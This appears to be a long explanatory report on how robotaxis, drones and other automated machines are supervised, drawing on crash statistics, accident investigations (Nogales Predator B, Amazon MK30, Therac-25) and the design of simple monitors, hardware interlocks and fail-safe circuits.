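Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Without the mileage, a crash rate can't be calculated. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues from federal reports that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles driven, and counts five interventions by remote operators.

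Comparing Tesla's crash rate directly with Waymo's would be misleading, whichever company it favored. Waymo's figures cover cars with nobody at the wheel, whereas Tesla's early figures cover software working with a human monitor. If the monitors prevented some crashes, the software alone would have had more crashes than were recorded. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, but Tesla's mileage is an outside estimate based on paid miles. The crashes in the IIHS study all happened before the reporting rule changed, while Tesla's happened after.

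### Deaths

Deaths are rare, so it takes far more driving to estimate their rate. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet has to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower.

Waymo passed 250 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second car hit the rider and drove off. Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly. Both crashes still have to count when comparing Waymo with human drivers, because the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing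 wrong.

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, and explains that it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its count of about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries sets a ceiling for the period to June 2026, apart from any cases still waiting for a police report. Each fatal crash raises the mileage a fleet needs:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
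|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

The right-hand column uses a benchmark more comparable to Waymo's record. The figure of 1.2 is based on deaths on all types of American roads, while a robotaxi company's record is based on how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes, and one death can involve several vehicles. In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary roads in the cities where Waymo drives were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

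Waymo said earlier in 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would have reached about 360 million miles by early December. With two fatal crashes, that mileage would be enough to show a rate below the 2.2 benchmark, but far short of what the 1.2 benchmark requires. So there is now some statistical evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it is weak, and a few more fatal crashes in a single week could undo it.

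Such a week may already have happened. On 16 November 2026, a fast oncoming car hit one of two Waymos stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into the other (The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that day that one person had life-threatening injuries. If that person died, the crash would add two to Waymo's total, since it involved two of its vehicles.

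There is also little evidence about crashes on fast roads. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets, and the company says it has driven too few motorway miles to analyse. About a fifth of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour, but none of Waymo's 64 crashes did.

Simulation can fill part of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since alcohol can't impair the software and it doesn't speed. Such simulations also can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

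### Failures a person aboard might have caught

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after misclassifying the collision as a side impact. It pulled over with the woman still underneath, as its designers intended it to do after a side impact. A safety operator could have prevented the dragging by keeping a foot on the brake.

Pulling over normally makes a damaged robotaxi safe, but in this case it caused the harm because the software had misinterpreted what had just happened. A hardware interlock that made the car pull over after every collision would have caused the same harm.

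Cruise's record also suggests that Waymo's figures may not apply to other companies. The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023. They judged that the Cruise car had caused or might have caused 22% of the 41 crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. They did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not calculate its crash rate.

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 addressed mistakes that most passengers would have noticed. In April, a Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, mostly the same fleet, after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

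A flooded road or a row of barriers is usually visible from a distance, so even a fairly inattentive safety operator might have had time to stop. A remote assistant could have recognised either from a camera picture, but only if the car had sent a request for help. Human drivers also enter flood water, sometimes fatally, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, and a new version can correct them all.

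Crash rates largely miss failures in which a car goes somewhere it should not be but hits nothing. A car that drives into a construction site without a collision, for example, adds miles to the record but no crash. The low crash rate is therefore good evidence about collisions in ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence about these rare failures.

### A child in Santa Monica

It is less clear that a person aboard would have helped in the crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at a primary school and, at about 8:30 a.m., was driving at 17 miles per hour past a queue of cars facing the other way. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran into the road between two stopped cars. The Waymo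 braked but hit her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said soon afterwards that the car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour before it hit her, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. By this account, a safety operator would not have helped, because the computer braked sooner than a person could.

The counter-argument is that a careful driver who saw parents dropping off children might have been going slower than 17 miles per hour before she appeared. The limit where the car hit her was 25 miles per hour, but the car had left a 15-mile-per-hour school zone only about 12 metres earlier. Slowing down in advance can matter more than reacting quickly, because with a one-second reaction and hard braking, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour but only about 6 metres from 10.

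Both arguments may be right. An operator could not have helped in the last second but might have in the ten seconds before it, by overriding the car. Many operators would not have been willing to override a car that was driving below the speed limit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### The staff behind the driverless miles

Remote assistants were available for all of Waymo's driverless miles, so its crash record is evidence about driverless cars with human support. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. No company discloses how often its staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how the crash rate would change without their help.

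Remote assistants could help or do harm in ways that would not show up in a crash rate. After the Santa Monica collision, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. In the Austin school bus case, an assistant's wrong answer led a stopped car to drive past the bus.

The federal database is little help because it lists driverless Waymos as having no operator and driverless Cruise cars as having a remote one, although both companies used remote staff. It also does not separate remote assistance from remote driving. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record who or what was controlling the vehicle immediately before impact, and to require every company to report mileage by month and place, listing supervised and driverless miles separately. Researchers could then compare the same company's cars with and without a supervisor aboard.

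## Accident records of drones

Most civil drone operators publish neither their crashes nor their flight hours, so nobody can calculate accident rates for them like those that insurers' researchers calculated for Waymo. The best figures come from the US Air Force, which has counted its drones' crashes and flight hours for decades. The evidence on civil drones comes mostly from a small number of crashes that investigators have reconstructed.

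### Which crashes get reported

Under Part 107, the remote pilot must report a flight to the FAA within ten days if it seriously injured someone, knocked someone unconscious, or did more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A crash that destroys only the drone does not have to be reported, so it may be missing from the FAA's records.

Under the NTSB's separate threshold, a drone crash counts as an accident if someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or if the drone has an airworthiness certificate or approval and suffers substantial damage. Amazon's test drones have experimental certificates, so the NTSB has files on crashes at a test site in Oregon that hurt nobody. But the agency did not investigate when an Amazon drone struck a cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 and did only minor damage, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

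In the European Union, operators whose flights need authorisation generally have to report safety problems within 72 hours. Operators of light camera drones in the low-risk category have to report an incident only if somebody dies or is seriously hurt, or if it involves a crewed aircraft. The United Kingdom kept much the same rule when it left the EU.

A threshold based on injuries leaves out near misses. In Switzerland, a delivery drone of a type that weighs up to 13.2 kilograms crashed about 50 metres from a group of kindergarten children. Neither the children nor their two teachers heard any warning signal, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report SUI-9903*. Swiss investigators examined the crash even though it injured no one. The NTSB recommended a much broader rule in 2007. It asked the FAA to make all drone operators report, within 30 days, every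 incident and malfunction that affects safety, according to the synopsis of its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*.

Even with a complete list of crashes, calculating a crash rate would require flight hours, which civil operators generally don't have to publish. Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and shopping, is a partial exception. By 2025 it claimed more than 100 million miles of autonomous flight with no serious injuries. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the upper limit at about three serious injuries per 100 million miles. The injury record doesn't show how often the drones crash, because most of the ground beneath them is empty. Wing, a sister company of Google, publicises its number of deliveries, which is not enough to calculate a rate per hour or per mile.

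### What the Air Force's figures show

The American armed forces call their worst accidents Class A mishaps. These now include any accident that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. The cost threshold was $1 million in the mid-2000s, so older rates include some accidents that would no longer count. The table gives rates for three kinds of drone fleet and for crewed aircraft. The years are US fiscal years, which end in September.

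| Air Force aircraft | Fiscal year | Accidents per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 2001–2005 | 14.2 (aircraft lost) |
| U-2, a crewed spy plane | 2001–2005 | 3.0 (aircraft lost) |
| Reaper | 2017 | 1.4 |
| All drones | 2016 | 3.58 |
| All drones | 2023 | 2.91 |
| All crewed aircraft | 2021 | 0.94 |
| All crewed aircraft | 2023 | 1.18 |

The Reaper is a larger successor to the Predator, and the Global Hawk is a high-altitude surveillance drone. According to Air Force Times (2018), all three had high accident rates when they entered service, and the rates fell as crews gained experience. The Reaper's 2017 rate, based on four accidents in 292,000 hours, was its lowest up to then, but the fleet averaged 7.2 Class A accidents a year from 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. That average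 would be about 2.5 per 100,000 hours if the fleet flew as much every year as it did in 2017.

The Global Hawk had one Class A accident between 2012 and 2017, while its annual hours almost tripled. Its accident rate clearly fell, but one accident is too few to estimate the rate reliably. A fleet that averaged as many as five accidents over the same hours could have had only one by chance.

Air Force Times (2022) gives the 2021 accident rate for crewed aircraft. In 2023, the drones' accident rate was about two and a half times that of crewed aircraft (Air Force Times, 2024). The Reaper compares better with crewed aircraft at the same stage of their service. Its rate changed over time much as the rates of five crewed Air Force types did, and a sixth type, the F-16 fighter, had a considerably higher rate.

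Rates per hour make an aircraft that flies long flights look safer, because take-off and landing are risky and it does them less often. If drone flights lasted 14 hours and crewed flights two, the 2023 rates would mean one serious accident in about 2,500 drone flights, against one in about 42,000 crewed flights. But a drone crash does not kill a crew, so the Air Force can reasonably accept cheaper designs with a single engine and fewer backups. The gap therefore can't be attributed only to having the pilot on the ground.

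Early Predator accidents mostly involved mechanical problems and badly designed ground stations. By the three years to September 2006, the accident rate had fallen by more than half, and human error contributed to 80% of the accidents. The crews had not necessarily got worse, because their share of accidents also rises when mechanical faults are fixed. For example, if a fleet has five mechanical accidents and five accidents from crew error a year, preventing four of the mechanical accidents raises the crews' share from 50% to 83%.

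The share of accidents involving human factors also varies by aircraft, from 21% to 68% across several types of American military drone. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes most of the Army's drone accidents to equipment failure, but reports a significant increase in those related to human error.

More recent figures are encouraging but do not separate drones from other aircraft. The Air Force had fewer Class A accidents in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, and its rate was even lower by late May 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. The latest public figures for the Reaper alone are for 2021.

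### The pilot who shut off the engine

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, the same model as the Reaper, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. The drone had a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres) and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). US Customs and Border Protection was using it to watch the Mexican border, and a pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from an Army airfield. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains how the pilot shut off the engine without realising it.

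The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether the console controlled the aircraft or the camera. On the console controlling the aircraft, pushing the lever forward supplied fuel to the engine, and moving it to the middle cut off the fuel. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and agents usually left it in the middle, which locked the setting.

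Soon after the pilot began a shift at 3 a.m., the flying console froze, and he decided to take control from the camera console. The checklist called for him to match the levers on the two consoles first, with a second person helping. He didn't match the levers or have anyone help, and later said he had been in a hurry. When control passed to the camera console at 3:32:57, its lever was still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed.

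An engine-out warning appeared four seconds later. The aircraft kept sending data until 3:35:03, so the pilot had a little over two minutes to push one lever forward. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

The ground station made that diagnosis hard. The upper screen of the camera console did not normally show engine readings, because the camera operator had no use for them. The lower screen mixed the engine warning with less important ones, and every fault set off the same tone. A technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had dropped. The pilot could tell that the aircraft was losing height but not why, and incorrectly said that the second console had frozen too.

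The technician then switched off the ground antenna on purpose. With no radio link, the Predator was supposed to climb and fly a preset route until somebody regained contact, but it could not climb without an engine. It glided down until hills blocked the radio signal. To save battery power, it had already shut down its satellite link and the transponder that gave air traffic controllers its position and height. It hit rising ground about a quarter of an hour after the data stopped.

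A second supervisor would probably have saved the aircraft. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B, and Customs had approved him to fly it only with an instructor in the ground station. The instructor was in a building across the airfield, and the pilot phoned him for help. When the instructor arrived, he said the levers were in the wrong position, but the antenna was already off. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause.

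It also criticised the organisations supporting the pilot. A log listed 16 console freezes since the previous December, and staff had come to treat them as routine. Two happened just before this flight. The technician got both consoles working by swapping their processor cards, and the aircraft took off.

In July 2004, the crew of a very similar Coast Guard drone had cut off its fuel in the same way while changing positions, but they restarted the engine. The NTSB's letter mentions this incident in a footnote. Without the later crash, it might have gone unnoticed outside the organisations involved.

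After the crash, General Atomics' ground station was to be changed to block the transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This interlock on the supervisor's own command is simple because it only compares lever positions. By October 2007, the NTSB had not received enough detail to say whether the change worked.

### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 takes off, flies and lands by itself, so no pilot can move the wrong lever, as the Nogales pilot did. It weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms) and flies at about 67 miles per hour. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* records that one crashed in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024, after a recent software update gave it a wrong altitude and its engines lost power. It was one of two MK30s that crashed during tests that month for the same reason.

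According to DroneDJ (2025), the update had made the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, more sensitive. In rain, the lidar falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software turned off the propellers. Both drones were more than 200 feet up, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*.

An object dropped from 200 feet (61 metres) reaches the ground in about 3.5 seconds, or slightly longer with air resistance. If a remote pilot was watching and took 2.5 seconds to understand what had happened and press a restart button, the drone would already have fallen 31 metres and be moving at about 55 miles per hour. To stop in the remaining 30 metres, its propellers would instantly have to produce lift of about twice its weight while keeping it level. A person therefore had almost no chance of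 saving it. Human judgment would have been more useful before take-off, when someone could have refused to fly the new landing software in rain until it had been tested in rain.

Amazon's older MK27 drone had a physical check on its lidar. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when it landed. The software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30.

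On that description, the older design should have prevented the December crashes. The lidar would have indicated a landing, but neither prong could have been pushed in at 200 feet. A prong jammed in the pressed position would have defeated the check by supplying the second vote. Futurism's *Droning On* quotes an Amazon spokesperson calling it "irresponsible" to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. Amazon is right that nobody has tested this, but rain on a laser sensor cannot press a switch, and a backup needs that kind of independence. Software still counted the votes, so the prongs were not a complete hardware interlock.

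Amazon lost another MK30 in Oregon on 21 February 2025, during a test of its emergency landing. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30 to make it come down. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground beside the cart. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

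A supervisor had a better chance to intervene here than in December. The drone was already safe on the ground, and a command to cut the motors would have kept it there. The report doesn't give the time between landing and take-off, so it is unclear whether a person could have sent the command in time. An interlock could also have kept the drone on the ground, by preventing any drone that has hit something from taking off again until a person allows it.

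Two Amazon MK30 drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Workers had put the crane up by 8 a.m., and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The crane operator stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

At 67 miles per hour, a drone covers 30 metres a second, so a person who spotted the crane on camera from 300 metres away would have had ten seconds to send the drone round it. That is probably too short for someone supervising several drones, though long enough for someone watching only one. Stopping the second drone would have needed much less skill, because a supervisor who knew that one drone had just failed on a route could have held the others back without knowing why it failed.

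### Which failures a person can stop

The time available to respond and the state of the radio link matter more than how closely someone is watching. The table sorts the main cases by cause.

| Cause | Case | Time to act | Could a supervisor have saved the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | Predator B, Nogales, 2006 | About 2 minutes with a working link | Yes, a second trained person probably could |
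| Wrong sensor data | MK30s, Oregon, December 2024 | About 3.5 seconds | Almost certainly not |
| Undetected obstacle | MK30s, Tolleson, 2025 | Perhaps 10 seconds for the first drone, longer for the second | Possibly the first, probably the second |
| Lost link | Fly-away at Goodwood, England, 2019 | None once commands stopped arriving | No |
| Mechanical failure | Air taxi prototype, England, 2023 | A second or two | No |
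| Mechanical failure | Reaper, Middle East, August 2025 | Enough for two restart attempts | No |

The VA-1X, a British air taxi prototype, was hovering at 30 feet under a remote pilot's control when a propeller blade came off. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2024) traced this to a failed glue joint. The unbalanced propeller broke the structure holding it and damaged the wiring, which cut the thrust from two motors. The flight control system kept the aircraft level, but it came down too fast to avoid serious damage. The remaining motors made the descent somewhat slower than free fall, which would take 1.4 seconds from 30 feet, but the pilot had no spare thrust.

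A crew can lose control of a drone even when they can see it. In March 2025, a Tekever AR3 on a training flight in Wales, within its crew's sight and no higher than 400 feet, suddenly pitched down and banked sharply into the ground. The manufacturer concluded that a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface, had probably failed (AAIB, 2025). If so, the pilot's commands could have reached the aircraft without moving the control surface. The aircraft recorded the commands sent to the servos but not the servos' movements, so the investigators could not confirm the failure.

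A third British case may belong to this group. In April 2025, a fire cut power to the motors of a Malloy T600XL during a test flight. The AAIB's *Anniversary Statement* (2026) confirms the fire and the loss of control, and says a final report will follow.

Altitude gives a remote crew more time to respond to a mechanical failure, but some failures leave the crew no way to save the aircraft. In December 2024, a coupling failed on a Reaper over the Mediterranean and disconnected the propeller from the engine, a loss of thrust that the U.S. Air Force called unrecoverable. Another Reaper came down in August 2025, on its first flight after an engine change, at a cost of $23.6 million (the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*). A damaged wire had probably shut down its fuel system. The crew in South Dakota tried twice to restart the engine, but Task & Purpose reports that they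 had no hope of saving the aircraft. In such cases, a crew can sometimes steer the glide away from people, which could matter more over a city than over a desert.

Supervision helps most with operator error, but much of that error occurs only because a person is flying the drone, which complicates the case for requiring more supervision. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would remove many opportunities for such error by limiting the flight coordinator to a few simple commands. But a coordinator who can only reroute or land a drone has fewer ways to deal with an unexpected fault.

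The instructor who could have corrected the pilot at Nogales was absent, but having a second person involved does not always help. In September 2023, a Reaper crashed into the sea after an inexperienced pilot made mistakes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, investigators found that an overbearing superior had added to the pressure and made the mistakes worse.

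## Why interlocks are kept separate from the main software

Amazon's older delivery drone had a physical landing check that the company left off the newer model. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made a similar change when it designed the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with a beam of either electrons or X-rays. The earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked without the computer. AECL replaced many of these with software checks. The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died, according to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

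### A correction made too quickly

To produce X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one it used for electron treatment. The beam hit a target, which gave off X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the energy and evened out the rest. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam instead. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and the software had to match the turntable's position to the beam's strength.

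On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. She changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen while one part of the software was still setting up the machine for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. Because of a programming mistake, that part checked for corrections only at the start of the setup, so it missed hers. Another part registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, which left the beam at X-ray strength with no target or filter in its path.

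The screen showed that the beam was ready, and the operator switched it on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. The same fault killed a second patient in Tyler that spring.

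The operator was present, supervising, and had working controls, but she had no way to tell that anything was seriously wrong. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged, the intercom was broken, and the machine's reading was far too low.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. A physicist in Chicago noticed that its fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students were learning to use the machine. The students were editing the settings in unusual ways, and the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines provide something close to a controlled experiment, because the same error killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked these hardware interlocks.

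Fixing that error would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because a different one caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software used a counter to record that the turntable still needed checking, and skipped the check when the counter was at zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through the program but could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed a button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place.

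AECL then added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. It also fitted an independent sensor and an interlock for the turntable. These devices could protect patients from software errors that nobody had found yet.

One of Leveson and Turner's main lessons is that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They blame AECL as well as the software, because the company repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible and did not properly investigate early reports.

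### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

Engineers have turned this lesson into a general design with three parts. A complex controller runs the machine, a simple monitor checks that the machine stays within safe limits, and a switch hands control to a backup when the machine exceeds them. The backup may be a proven older controller or just a way of reaching the safe state. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the example of the Boeing 777, which has a second, simpler controller based on the older 747's.

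The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem and decided what to do, but could not control the student's aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce the design.

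A monitor has to step in while the backup can still prevent the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid the wall. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule for when to step in. At each check, the monitor calculates what could happen if the complex controller kept control until the next check and the backup then took over. If the machine could end up in a forbidden state, the backup takes over immediately.

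Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 70 miles per hour towards a stopped vehicle, and the monitor checks ten times a second. The car covers about 3 metres between checks and needs 70 metres to brake, so the backup must take over once the gap is less than 73 metres. This is about half the 148 metres that an attentive driver needs.

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a small wheeled rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. Ten times a second, it went through these steps:

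1. A laser sensor measured the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and at 45 degrees to each side.
2. The neural network used the distances to propose a speed and a direction.
3. The monitor compared the same distances with three safety zones.
4. If the rover was outside all three zones, the neural network's command went to the motors unchanged. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one.
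5. In the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover. A human operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

The last step is an interlock that requires a supervisor. When researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the neural network's speed commands, but the monitor limited the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

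The monitor was not a hardware interlock because it ran on the same chip as the neural network. A program called a hypervisor divided the chip into two virtual computers, and only the neural network's side had internet access. A fault in the hypervisor, the chip or its power supply could still disable both sides. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the design is safe only if the monitor and the backup run correctly, which is a good reason to give them their own hardware.

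There is also a standard for drones, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM (2021). Under this standard, if a monitor finds that a complex function is working incorrectly or making the drone unsafe, it disengages that function and starts a recovery function. One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

The same design can enforce supervision if the monitor checks for a supervisor instead of an obstacle. For example, it could check that a remote pilot's link is working and start the recovery function when the link fails.

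### Monitors in automated cars

A simple backup is harder to find for a car than for a radiation machine. Switching off the beam is always safe, but just stopping a car can be very risky in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, as Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. Their backup must therefore be able to steer to the side of the road, which requires sensors and some path planning. It is simpler than the main system but much more complicated than a relay.

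A second copy of the main system would not solve the problem, because it would contain the same design mistakes. Two different systems might disagree, and the car would then need a way to choose between them.

Even a monitor that can only brake has to distinguish real hazards from harmless objects. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor in simulation. They made the driving software behave as if the road were clear, then put a stationary obstacle in front of the car. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a monitor, and in none with a simple laser-based one.

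When the obstacle was moved into the next lane, where it posed no danger, the car without a monitor finished all ten runs. The monitor could not detect which lane the obstacle was in, so it braked the car to a halt in nine of the ten. On a real motorway, a monitor of this kind would prevent some crashes and probably cause others by stopping cars in front of traffic for no reason.

Bansal and colleagues reduced the needless stops by letting the monitor use the driving software's estimate of where the lanes were. The car then finished seven runs out of ten and still never hit an obstacle in its own lane, but the monitor was no longer fully independent. Suppose that lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, and that each fault has an even chance of affecting the next part of the system. By their formulas, the chance of an overall failure is 75% with no monitor, 50% with a separate monitor,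 and 62.5% with one that uses the lane estimate.

These results assume that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move. The guarantee would not have covered the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, because she was walking across the road.

### Stopping when the power is lost

A circuit that stops a machine can be wired in two ways. In the first, the circuit sends a current only when the machine has to stop, and that current trips a switch. In the second, a continuous current holds the switch closed. When the current stops, a spring opens the switch and the machine stops.

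The first kind is weaker because it needs power to stop the machine in an emergency. A broken wire, a blown fuse, a flat battery or a loose connector would leave it unable to act, and nobody would notice until the next test or emergency. In the second kind, any of these faults stops the machine at once, so the fault is obvious and, if stopping is safe, harmless. Railway engineers applied this fail-safe principle to signals.

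The second kind can still fail dangerously. The contacts of a switch can weld together, or a damaged wire can touch a live one and keep the current flowing. These faults are fewer, and an engineer can look for them specifically.

The principle also applies to supervisors. An emergency stop button works only if somebody is there to press it, so an absent or unconscious supervisor has the same effect as a broken wire in the first kind of circuit. A dead man's switch, which the supervisor has to keep holding down, stops the machine when the supervisor lets go. After the Therac-25 accidents, AECL added a foot switch to the machine that stopped the movement of certain parts unless the operator held it closed.

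### How often an interlock fails when needed

An interlock can go unused for months, so it may break long before anyone needs it. Engineers estimate the chance that it will be broken when needed from two numbers. One is λ (lambda), the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the interlock unable to stop the machine and give no sign of it. The other is *T*, the time between tests.

Suppose an interlock has a dangerous failure rate, λ, of one per 100,000 hours, or 0.00001 per hour, and a technician tests it about once a month, at an interval *T* of 730 hours. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for *T*/2 on average. The average chance that the interlock is broken when needed is therefore about λ*T*/2, which is 0.00001 × 730 ÷ 2 = 0.00365, or one in 274. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 needed its interlock once a year, the fleet would have about 11 interlock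 failures a year when the interlock was needed.

The obvious improvement is to add a second, identical interlock (engineers call each one a channel), with either able to stop the machine alone. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed *t* hours after a test is about (λ*t*)². Averaged over the interval *T* between tests, this is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.00002. Squaring 0.00365 gives a figure that is slightly too low, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same point in the interval, just before the next test.

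But two identical channels are rarely independent. They may share a power supply, a batch of faulty parts or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Suppose 10% of dangerous failures are common-cause failures, which disable both channels at once. These contribute 0.1 × 0.00365 = 0.000365. The other 90% disable both channels only if each fails separately, which adds about 0.000014. The total is about 0.0004, roughly 20 times the figure for independent channels.

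| Arrangement | Chance of failure when needed | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, monthly test | 0.00365 | 274 |
| Two independent channels, monthly test | 0.00002 | 56,000 |
| Two channels with 10% common-cause failures, monthly test | 0.0004 | 2,600 |
| One channel, test every 10 hours | 0.00005 | 20,000 |

A third identical channel would hardly help, because the common-cause failures would disable it too. A car could instead test its interlock automatically before each trip, which would be cheaper. Going by the last row of the table, even a single channel tested this way would do better than two channels tested monthly, but only if the automatic test can find every dangerous failure, which is unlikely.

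The formula also applies only to parts that fail at random, as a relay does when it wears out. A software error is present from the start, and two copies of the same program will fail together. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 0.00000000001, without giving a reason. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch and changed the design. It claimed at least a 100,000-fold improvement, but four more overdoses followed.

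### The case for separate hardware

A software update can't remove a physical circuit or change how it works. This matters for automated vehicles because their makers update the main software often, and each update can introduce a fault like the one that made Amazon's drones shut off their propellers in the rain. If the monitor is separate, engineers don't have to repeat its safety checks every time the main controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. But a manufacturer can still leave out the hardware when it designs a new model, as both AECL and Amazon did with a physical safeguard.

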